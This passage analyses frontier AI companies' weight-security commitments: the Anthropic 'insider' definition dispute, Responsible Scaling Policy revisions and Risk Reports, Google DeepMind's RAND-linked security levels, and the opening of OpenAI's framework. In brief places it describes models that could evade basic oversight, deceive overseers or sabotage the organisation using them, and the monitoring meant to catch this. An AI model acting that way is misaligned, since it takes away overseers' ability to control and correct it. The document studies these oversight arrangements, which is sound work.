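Some evidence supports a broader reading of "insider". One commenter searched the 2024 RAND report and found a passage that gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which implies that there are others, although almost every other passage on insiders mentions only employees. Anthropic later used the term broadly too. The July 2026 version of its policy refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", and another passage in it counts AI systems as insiders. Neither passage makes clear whether a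 technician at Amazon is an insider.

The number of people the exclusion covers depends on which meaning is used, and neither Habryka nor Karnofsky had a published count. Habryka and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100, but he estimated that Karnofsky's definition, as he first understood it, covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky disagreed, saying he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights and that most of those covered would be Anthropic's own people.

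Anthropic justified the exclusion on the grounds that it covered few people, so the number matters. To use an invented figure, suppose each person covered has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 1 per cent with 100 people and about 26 per cent with 3,000. The exclusion may therefore not be reasonable for everyone who can get near a server, even if it is reasonable for a small group of vetted researchers.

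Habryka then pointed out that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not authorised access to the weights, and that a data centre's staff can physically reach those systems. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and that after asking around he still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently. He later clarified that he considered partners' employees who have physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, to be in scope, which made much of Habryka's original argument relevant again.

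### Three people and three readings

Three months later, in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic repeated the footnote's definition of a sophisticated insider almost unchanged: an insider who has standing access to the systems that process weights, or who can ask for temporary access. The definition still doesn't specify who is an insider, so who it covers depends on what the reader takes "insider" to mean.

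The question of who counts as an insider arises for an Anthropic researcher with approved access to the weights, a cloud company's technician who can open the servers but has no permission to access the weights, and an executive at the same cloud company.

| Person | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff (Habryka) | Insiders are people with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Insiders are all people with access to the machines |
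|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with approved access | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud technician with physical access only | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Cloud executive | Covered | Excluded if authorised, otherwise covered | Excluded if able to get access to the machines |

Habryka reads the standard as covering both people at the cloud company, at least when they act as part of a corporate espionage team. Step 1 of the argument holds, apart from the possible exception for Google, and whether Anthropic is in breach depends on steps 3 and 4. The standard less clearly covers a technician acting alone, because its list of attackers in scope doesn't include dishonest employees of another company.

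If "insider" means anyone who can access the machines, step 1 fails, and so does the conclusion. The promise about corporate espionage would still cover theft by a company that doesn't host Claude and has to break in from outside. But it would leave out the companies best placed to take the weights, including Google, which builds models that compete with Claude.

Karnofsky's reading gives the least clear result. Step 1 holds for the technician but may fail for the executive, since Anthropic has not said whether anyone at that level has authorised access. In Habryka's scenario, an executive gives the order and technicians carry it out. If the executive is excluded and the technicians are covered, the definition doesn't determine whether Anthropic has promised to stop them from acting together. Karnofsky first called the whole scenario out of scope and later put the technicians in scope, but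 did not say how to classify a case that involves both.

The controls Anthropic describes in February 2026 also make the technician an awkward case in practice. Besides requiring two-party approval, Anthropic lets only devices it manages log in to the systems containing the weights, and makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. These controls hinder the researcher, whom the standard excludes, much more than a technician who goes straight to the hardware without logging in. Anthropic says it plans for physical attacks, but none of the ten controls it lists specifically covers who can physically access a server in someone else's building. It may have others that it hasn't published.

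Even after narrowing the question of scope, the two sides still disagreed about step 4. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against all the groups in scope, including partners' employees with only physical access. He added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought this was unlikely. Neither produced evidence that an outsider could check, and the exchange ended without agreement.

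### What would have settled it

Habryka suggested three changes to the policy. He preferred an explicit exception for major cloud providers. Failing that, Anthropic could use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". He thought that choosing not to defend against the big American competitors could be a good decision, as long as the policy was clear about it.

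A definition would have to specify whose staff it covers, whether it means access to the weights or to the machines, and whether the standard still applies when an excluded person directs someone who is not excluded. Two sentences would be enough to state Karnofsky's reading: "An insider is anyone we have authorised to access model weights, whoever employs them. Other staff of the companies that host our models are in scope, even when an insider directs them." If Anthropic doesn't believe it can meet the commitment in the second sentence, it needs Habryka's exception: "We do not claim to prevent theft by the companies that host our models."

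Under version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what an unintentionally ambiguous passage means, and Anthropic said it would aim to clarify the passage in its next update. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision. The next update, a complete rewrite in February 2026, did not define the word, and neither did the version that took effect in July. In April 2026, Anthropic did reword two other parts of the policy because readers had found them unclear, one on the threshold for automated AI research and one on Anthropic's freedom to pause development when the policy doesn't require it.

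## What replaced Anthropic's higher tiers in 2026?

Anthropic never wrote its ASL-4 security standard. It rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the higher tiers with a table covering four kinds of dangerous ability. For each one, the table separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Protection from state attackers appears only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own.

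Version 2.2 required ASL-4 security for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, unless a competitor had developed such a model first without equivalent safeguards. The rewrite requires Anthropic to meet the higher standard only if its competitors' progress or conduct satisfies certain conditions.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one company pauses to build better defences while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. An appendix adds that lists of required controls had proved too rigid for future capability levels. That is a fair criticism of version 1.0, but Anthropic had already replaced its ASL-3 list with a required outcome in 2024 and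 never had a list for ASL-4, so rigid lists don't explain why it dropped the ASL-4 requirement.

Under the recommendations, a developer should be able to make an argument showing that certain people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing its weights. This test is about harm, whereas the ASL-3 Security Standard was about how hard the weights are to steal. A developer with mediocre security could in principle pass the new test if thieves would gain little, as when an open-weight model is just as capable.

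Anthropic still uses the ASL names for the safeguards it has in place. Its February 2026 Risk Report put Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 but did not require it for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to find a stopgap or delete the weights if a model needed ASL-3 security and the company wasn't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no such rule.

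### The table, row by row

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. It left the recommendations on weight theft as they were, but it changed the point at which two of them apply. In version 3.4 the security parts of the table come to this:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
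| Replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at RAND SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Sabotage the organisation that relies on it | Report on the models' behaviour and on monitoring | Internal restrictions, code review and monitoring of AI systems |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research | Ambitious security research and close monitoring of AI development | Security roughly at RAND SL4, and protection from insiders with full access |

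Anthropic's best models are already in the row for known weapons, where Anthropic asks less of the industry than of itself. Its recommendation for the industry covers precautions against "opportunistic" attackers, a word Anthropic also used for the attackers ASL-2 had to stop and RAND uses for OC2. Anthropic's example of a suitable precaution is central control over third-party applications and software updates. ASL-3 also covers organised crime and corporate espionage teams. However, the recommendation's overall test is about theft by individuals and "relatively small teams", and ten experienced criminals could reasonably count as a small team. A developer that took the test seriously might therefore need more than the listed precautions.

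Anthropic's plan for this row is to keep its measures at least as robust as they are now. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the new policy requires, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers, but can't assure any particular level of effectiveness against future ones. Before the rewrite, Anthropic was required to be highly protected. Now it expects to be, but firmly promises only that its protections won't get weaker. The same protections will stop fewer attackers as attackers improve, though Anthropic says it will keep adapting them.

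SL4 first appears in the row for new weapons. In version 3.0, a model met this row's threshold if it could significantly help teams, such as moderately resourced ones with expert backing, develop weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold to a model that can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts this as the main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. A model that made a dangerous team much faster without replacing a specialist might no longer meet the threshold.

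For a model that crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Its own plan is ASL-3 security or better, applied to a wider range of uses. That minimum is much weaker than the recommendation, because ASL-3 doesn't cover the targeted state operations that SL4 is mostly meant to withstand. Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to the weapons the threshold covers and share them with policymakers, but this doesn't make the weights harder to steal. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had expected CBRN-4, the nearest equivalent threshold, to require ASL-4 security.

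The measures in the sabotage row are meant to stop an AI system from damaging the company that uses it. Neither column in that row covers theft by outsiders.

The last row has the most demanding recommendation. A developer should be able to argue that stealing the model would not make anyone, including teams backed by "top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic again suggests SL4, though a model that can automate AI research might well attract an OC5 operation, which would call for SL5. Anthropic says the requirement should match the strongest plausible attackers, so SL4 is better taken as an estimate than a ceiling. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it means RAND's goal for SL4 or its list of controls.

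The standard excludes attackers who are themselves subject to a credible, industry-wide safety regime. If all the leading American and Chinese developers accepted such a regime, for instance, none would have to treat the others as threats to its weights. The standard would then depend on which attackers remained outside the regime.

The same row sets a much higher standard for protection from insiders than ASL-3, which doesn't cover malicious employees with the highest level of access. Under this standard, even those employees shouldn't get significant help in causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic applies it to everyone up to the chief executive.

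Anthropic's plan here includes research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also includes what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development and AI systems that search them for threats. Anthropic says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. In its plans for known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommendations listed beside them, but it doesn't say this in either of the two SL4 rows.

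Anthropic has also changed the threshold for automated research. The February version kept the old AI R&D-5 test of two years of progress in one year. Under the July version, the threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

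The July wording leaves out cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a shortage of computers would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems working as researchers made up the whole shortfall. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but it would not meet the threshold, because progress would be no faster than before. That fits Anthropic's stated purpose of catching the start of runaway self-improvement, but it makes less sense as a trigger for security, because a state with a weaker AI programme would have just as much to gain from stealing such a model.

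### When SL4 would bind Anthropic

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's commitments about competitors. Two of them can delay Anthropic's work, but both apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the automated research threshold. A model that crosses only the threshold for new weapons triggers neither commitment, even though the table recommends SL4 for it.

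Anthropic sets out three scenarios:

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations, and delay development and release as necessary until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor is careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work until it does.
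- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

SL4 comes closest to being binding when Anthropic is in the lead, but even then the requirement is to make a strong argument. Under the recommendations, such an argument would "likely" mean SL4, so Anthropic could still argue that other measures are enough. When every competitor is careful, Anthropic has to match their overall record, so it could make up for weaker protection of its weights with, for example, better filters against misuse. If no competitor had reached SL4, Anthropic wouldn't need SL4 to match them.

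Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have models that can automate AI research. One rival has reached SL4 and the other guards its weights badly. Anthropic isn't in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither of the commitments that involve a delay applies. Anthropic only has to make a significant effort to match the careful rival, on measures that would be no more burdensome for it than for that rival. Anthropic left this gap deliberately, because it thinks that holding back alone would do harm in a close race with a careless competitor.

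Even when Anthropic has a lead, it may not have to pause for long. If SL4 took three years to build and the lead lasted one (both figures are invented), Anthropic could resume after a year with two years of security work left. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Since April, the policy has said that Anthropic may pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so, but the decision remains the company's.

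### The Roadmap's security goals

The plans in the table draw on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals that it will grade itself on, "not hard commitments". It can change them, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it failed to reach it. These are the goals that bear on theft or tampering:

| Goal | Due | Status in October 2026 |
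|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious research projects on security | 1 April 2026 | Done, with two projects |
| List the parts of an isolated research environment, with a first analysis of costs and timelines | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic |
| Build a prototype of inference verification | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Keep central records of critical AI development and have AI check them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
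| Harden internal systems across the board | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of past versions, lists seven candidates for the research projects. One would have studied whether confidential computing, which RAND puts at SL4, could protect models throughout their development. Another was a pilot in which researchers would use models only through an interface, without handling the raw weights. This proposal suggests that some of Anthropic's staff still worked directly on the weights in February 2026, though RAND expects a restriction like this at SL3. Anthropic instead chose a mock research environment from the list and added inference verification, which wasn't on it.

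The mock environment was meant to show what Anthropic's main work would look like under extreme security and how much slower it would be. It would simulate, on a very small scale, networks cut off from the outside world, a few limited remote connections and physical security to match.

On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months and moved the staff to its broader hardening goal, which it expected to benefit safety more. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. This doubt matters more for SL5 than for SL4, because RAND calls for complete isolation only at SL5.

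The hardening work had begun in early April, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before going back to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic made its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. It also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This cut lowers the risk from insiders that ASL-3 doesn't require Anthropic to defend against, because fewer of them now have standing access.

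Anthropic's reasons for the effort included the spread of autonomous AI agents inside the company and a new model, Mythos, that was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. ASL-3 does not cover protection against many of those attackers, so the company evidently thought it needed better security than its own standard required.

The Roadmap's 19 October update is more encouraging about isolation than the May update. Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and looked into the systems that would take longest to change. It had listed the necessary controls and begun putting them into production. It also planned to run inference (answering requests with a finished model) in isolated environments "in the near future".

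This leaves out some of the original project. Most of the effort went into measuring lost productivity, and Anthropic set aside the matching physical security in favour of other work. The update gives no figure for the lost productivity and doesn't revisit the doubt raised in May. The plan to isolate inference doesn't cover the research and training that the mock environment was meant to represent.

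Inference verification checks that each output came from a particular set of weights. It is meant to detect tampering, since an intruder could have altered a model after training to sabotage Anthropic's work or make the model serve someone else. The prototype runs on Anthropic's live systems. While building it, the company began to sign all of the text that its models pass around internally, which caught one rare and harmless fault. The technique would be useful against a state that wanted to corrupt Claude, but it would not affect someone who copied the weights and ran them elsewhere.

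That leaves hardening as the main goal for preventing theft. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the security of its computing platform and the physical security of data centres to the goal, because it is building more of its own centres and running more of its software directly on the machines. Anthropic also thinks AI systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but a model could cross the threshold for which it recommends SL4 several months before the hardening is due.

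### What the Risk Reports leave out of scope

The new policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The first two reports each have an appendix on weight security. In February Anthropic carried over the exclusions from version 2.2.

Anthropic changed its explanation for excluding some attackers. It had previously said mainly that theft by them would add little to the danger. The February report says that stopping sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This argument is about what Anthropic can do rather than what the models require, so it would hold however dangerous the models became.

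Two appendices of the report also differ on which state attackers are out of scope. One excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, while the other excludes state attackers with "capabilities like novel zero-day attack chains". An intelligence agency that targeted Anthropic with ordinary fake login pages would be out of scope under the first description but arguably in scope under the second. An agency that used a new zero-day against thousands of companies at once would arguably be in scope under the first but out of scope under the second.

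Anthropic published the second report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). According to the summary of its security appendix in the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 label and still aimed its protections at criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks remained out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop them.

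Anthropic also expected the problem to get worse, partly because attackers are improving faster than defences as models become more capable. It also expected stealing the weights to become more attractive as other ways of getting an unguarded model became harder. Stricter customer checks make it harder to open an account under a false name, and Anthropic is also making it less effective to train a copy on Claude's answers.

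The August appendix lists ten controls, the same number as in February, and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In February it marked a redaction on only one control, two-party approval, though it also withheld a neighbouring appendix. There are good reasons to withhold details that could help thieves find weaknesses. Anthropic has also restricted access to the full text inside the company. Its policy used to require it to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July has required it to show them to at least 200 employees.

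Discussing the appendix, thezvi objected that ASL-3 was no longer enough. The most capable model in the February report was Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic's models had improved a good deal, and it had an unreleased system, known only as Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Thezvi thought the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, yet Anthropic's standard still excluded attacks by the same states and insiders.

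## How does Google DeepMind tie its tiers to the RAND levels?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used its own security levels when it first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, but replaced them with RAND's in February 2025. Since then it has matched a RAND level to each of its misuse and AI research thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). In April 2026 it added Security Level 2+, which falls between RAND's second and third levels. Google recommends these levels to every developer, but it hasn't promised to reach them itself in every case. Version 3.1 was still the latest version listed on the Google DeepMind website in July 2026, and Google was still using the categories it introduced in October.

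### Five levels with nothing attached

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the company described five levels of protection and gave rough RAND equivalents for four of them, citing a RAND working paper:

| Google's level in 2024 | Main measures | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, status quo | Multifactor login, basic access control, red-team tests | None given |
| 1, controlled access | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models, with development models kept apart from production ones | SL3 |
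| 2, lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone, except for a business need | SL3 to SL4 |
| 3, high-trust developer environments | Developers can reach models only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | SL4 |
| 4, advanced protection | People generally can't reach the weights at all, and the chips support confidential computing | SL5 |

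Google's level numbers are easy to confuse with RAND's. Google estimated that its level 2 was well above RAND's SL2, and it later recommended SL2 for most of its thresholds in 2025.

Google also named seven CCLs, such as helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, but left matching them to security levels for later. It therefore described level 3 without specifying which models needed it.

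Early critics said that the framework committed Google to little, and its wording supports them. Google called the framework "exploratory" and listed measures that "may be applied". It was "aiming" to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with model size, data and better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the firmest passage, Google said that if a model came close to a CCL before its protections were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development" or add procedures such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. Outsiders couldn't check that promise because Google hadn't said what security was appropriate for any CCL.

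### The move to RAND's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) filled that gap by recommending and explaining a RAND level for each misuse CCL. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said the levels would help identify where the strongest efforts against theft were needed. Google kept this arrangement in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

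| Critical Capability Level | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1: helps people with limited resources cause severe harm with such weapons | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Cyber autonomy 1: makes attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper | SL2 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Cyber uplift 1: gives significant help with high-impact attacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
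| Harmful manipulation 1: can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Not yet included | SL2 | SL2+ |
| AI research acceleration 1 ("uplift" in 2.0): substantially speeds up AI progress | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| AI research automation 1 ("autonomy" in 2.0): fully automates AI research | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

Google did not change any recommended level between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 3.1 it raised the levels for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, and left the two levels for AI research unchanged. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 also had thresholds for models that might deceive their overseers, but Google gave these no security level.

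Google rewrote the thresholds in version 3.0, and their wording matters as much as the security level assigned to each. In 2.0, the acceleration threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Since 3.0, it has covered only a model that has been used in this way, and Google has removed the example. Read strictly, the threshold doesn't cover a new model that could double the pace of research until Google has used it and progress has sped up, and someone could steal the model before then.

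Google relies on its own experience because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does. That supports treating its own progress as evidence of what a model can do, but it doesn't help with a model nobody has used yet. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each CCL, though, which should give some warning.

The move to RAND also made the framework less specific about controls. Google follows RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, and version 3.1 describes SL3 and SL4 in a footnote each. SL4 "may include" isolating the weights and improving data centre security. The framework no longer mentions the hardened workstations and confidential computing chips listed in 2024. Google described the protections that year without saying when they applied, whereas since 2025 it has said when the levels apply but given few details of the protections.

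### Google's reasons for each level

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google accepts that a stolen model could be highly damaging, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. It still sets the security level below SL3, because the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to attempt a theft at the level of RAND's OC3. This assumes that the thief would also be the user, but a crime syndicate could sell the weights or post them online.

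Google concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyber attacks. But it expects automated defences and changes in society to reduce the effect of a theft, so it thinks higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It reasons similarly about manipulation, where harm builds up more slowly and society can develop defences.

Google recommends SL3 for a model that accelerates AI research because a thief could use it to build more powerful models. It doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would benefit less. Once a model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same total cost, Google recommends SL4 despite the "substantial innovation costs", because anyone with enough computers could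 use such a model to reach far more dangerous capabilities quickly.

Google mentions the cost of security in all of these reasons except the one for weapons. It doesn't estimate that cost, so readers can't judge how much extra protection it would provide.

### What Security Level 2+ adds

Google's Security Level 2+ starts from SL2 and adds measures "designed to address risks from insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". SL2 covers neither group, so the new level extends protection to roughly the attackers in RAND's OC3, but not to states.

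Google gives examples of the extra measures:

- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, or sealed-off environments, for processing untrusted inputs
- red-team exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers, including advanced persistent threat groups (skilled hackers, often state-backed, who stay inside a network for a long time)
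- active searches for intruders and a round-the-clock response to incidents.

Reviewing training data is on the list because Google widened the purpose of its security measures in version 3.1 to include preventing unauthorized changes to a model. The review doesn't protect against theft. The red-team exercises may imitate state-backed groups, but Google doesn't claim that the level would stop them.

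Google doesn't explain why it chose "2+" over SL3, but its footnote on SL3 shows the difference. SL3 may include everything in 2+, plus measures to stop one person from reaching the weights alone, harden infrastructure and keep data from leaving. If the gang of ten criminals bribes an engineer with debts, a background check at 2+ might have turned up the debts, and the insider-risk team might notice the engineer behaving oddly. But none of the example measures for 2+ would stop an engineer with legitimate access from copying the weights alone, whereas at SL3 the engineer should need someone else's approval.

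2+ addresses the same attackers as SL3 but lacks SL3's main obstacles to them, so the name seems fair. To call the level SL3, Google would have had to adopt RAND's goal of likely stopping these attackers, and measures "designed to address risks" can fall well short of that goal. In its change log, Google describes the level more strongly, as one meant "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats".

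Level 2+ is harder for an outsider to check than SL2 or SL3. Outsiders can look up RAND's goals for SL2 and SL3, but RAND has no goal for 2+, and Google describes its own measures as ones it "may include, for example".

Some of the measures may not be new to Google either. In a passage on employees misusing models, which is a different risk from theft, Google lists background checks among its existing "baseline controls". When Google raised the level for the weapons threshold from SL2, it left its reason almost unchanged. The claim that OC3-level theft is unlikely made sense as an argument for SL2, but it doesn't explain why Google now wants protection from well-resourced groups.

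Google recommends 2+ for the weapons, cyber and manipulation critical capability levels (CCLs). It also treats 2+ as part of the foundation for SL3 and SL4, so 2+ is also useful for the AI research thresholds.

### Earlier assessment through Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for models that could do "significant but not severe" harm. Google doesn't quantify "significant" or "severe". There are two TCLs so far, one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. The second replaces an "illustrative" threshold from version 3.0. A model reaches this second level if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

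Suppose a model helps a small group enough to create a material risk of a chemical attack that would fall short of severe harm. Under version 3.0, the model would have been below the CCL, and Google would have accepted the risk without further conditions. Under 3.1, the model reaches the weapons TCL. Google must now test its safeguards against misuse and estimate the remaining risk, and an internal governance body must accept that risk before the model is released. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

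A model that reaches the stealth TCL gets periodic assessments, which also cover risky uses inside Google, such as automating AI research.

TCLs and alert thresholds both come before a CCL. Google uses alert thresholds to detect when a model may soon reach a CCL, so that the company can prepare. It uses TCLs to mark risks that it thinks need managing even if the model never reaches a CCL.

The change adds little to weight security, because Google recommends no security level for either TCL and only has to judge that its existing protection is adequate. Google DeepMind (2025) does say it applies some security measures before models reach a CCL, as part of normal development.

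### What Google will do and what it recommends

Google mostly uses "will" to describe procedures. It will assess a new frontier model before the first external release, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google will assess how close it is to the CCL. It will release a model that has reached a threshold only after the governance body accepts the remaining risk.

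Google uses the word "recommend" for its security levels, and each level is its view of the minimum "the field of frontier AI should apply". A newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, goes further than Google's wording when it says the company "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks".

Google applies a separate test to its own models. If a model reaches a CCL, Google will accept the protection of its weights in any of these cases:

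1. The protection reaches the recommended level.
2. Google otherwise judges it adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities or risks.
3. Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

The comparison with other models gives Google a lot of discretion. If a Google model reached the cyber CCL while a rival protected an equally capable one at only SL2, Google could stay at SL2 and call that adequate. Google doesn't specify whether it would compare itself with the best-protected rival or the worst.

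Google may also adjust a recommended level if a model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. This is sensible if anyone can download those models, but less convincing if they run only on their developers' servers, since a thief would still have to steal one. The exception was narrower in version 2.0, which required the comparable models to be widely available and not to have demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

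One clear strength of the test is that Google applies it to further development as well as to release, so a model that has reached a CCL should have adequately protected weights even if Google never releases it.

Google repeatedly says that the value of protection depends on what other developers do. It says that adopting certain measures would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It says its recommended security levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them" and are "of limited social utility if not". It also says SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

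Google's argument is weakest for a developer in the lead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is about 67 per cent. If only Google cuts its risk to 2 per cent, that chance falls to about 60 per cent. If all five do the same, it falls to about 10 per cent. But if Google's model is a year ahead of the rest, only Google's security matters for that year, and the same improvement cuts the chance of theft from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

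Later versions address part of the early criticism. Google now recommends a security level for every CCL and explains why. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for accepting a model with "if, for example". Version 3.1 dropped "for example", which makes the conditions look more like a test.

Google has become less definite about pausing, however. In version 1.0, a pause was one of two things it would do if protections weren't ready. In version 2.0, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold. Google still says it aims to prevent the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks, but it no longer says what happens to a model in development if the security for its weights isn't ready.

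### Which thresholds Gemini models have reached

The published results suggest that Google's models have approached some of these thresholds without crossing them. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, reached neither of the cyber CCLs then in force, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT. By February 2026, Google's models were closer to a cyber CCL. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but still didn't help attackers enough to meet the CCL, according to an extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google also found Gemini 3.1 Pro more capable at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro.

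When a model triggers an alert, Google must look more closely and draw up a response, but the recommended security level doesn't yet apply. The cyber abilities of Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore wouldn't have called for SL2 or 2+ under the framework. Under version 3.1, the response may even include moving the alert threshold, if Google finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL. That can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means Google can respond to an alert by delaying the next one, without adding protection. Google says its overall security "may commonly exceed" the levels it recommends, which leaves open what level a model below the thresholds gets.

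Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both CCLs and TCLs. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved. By these findings, Argon is below the acceleration threshold, for which Google recommends SL3, and further below the full automation threshold, for which it recommends SL4. Partial automation doesn't count towards the acceleration threshold until overall AI progress has substantially sped up.

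## What security does OpenAI require at High and Critical capability?

OpenAI doesn't tie either of its capability thresholds, High and Critical, to a RAND level or a list of attackers. For a model at High capability, it requires fairly standard security practices. For a model at Critical capability, it has promised since 2025 to halt development until it has specified stronger security. That promise first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model called Astra was Critical. The company paused some work on Astra and let the rest continue under new controls, which mainly address misuse and the model's own behaviour.

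### What triggers the requirements

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. In it, OpenAI promised security "appropriately tailored" to high-risk models, which could mean almost any degree of protection. The company also limited which models it could develop or deploy based on their level of risk, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in AGORA's database of AI policies.

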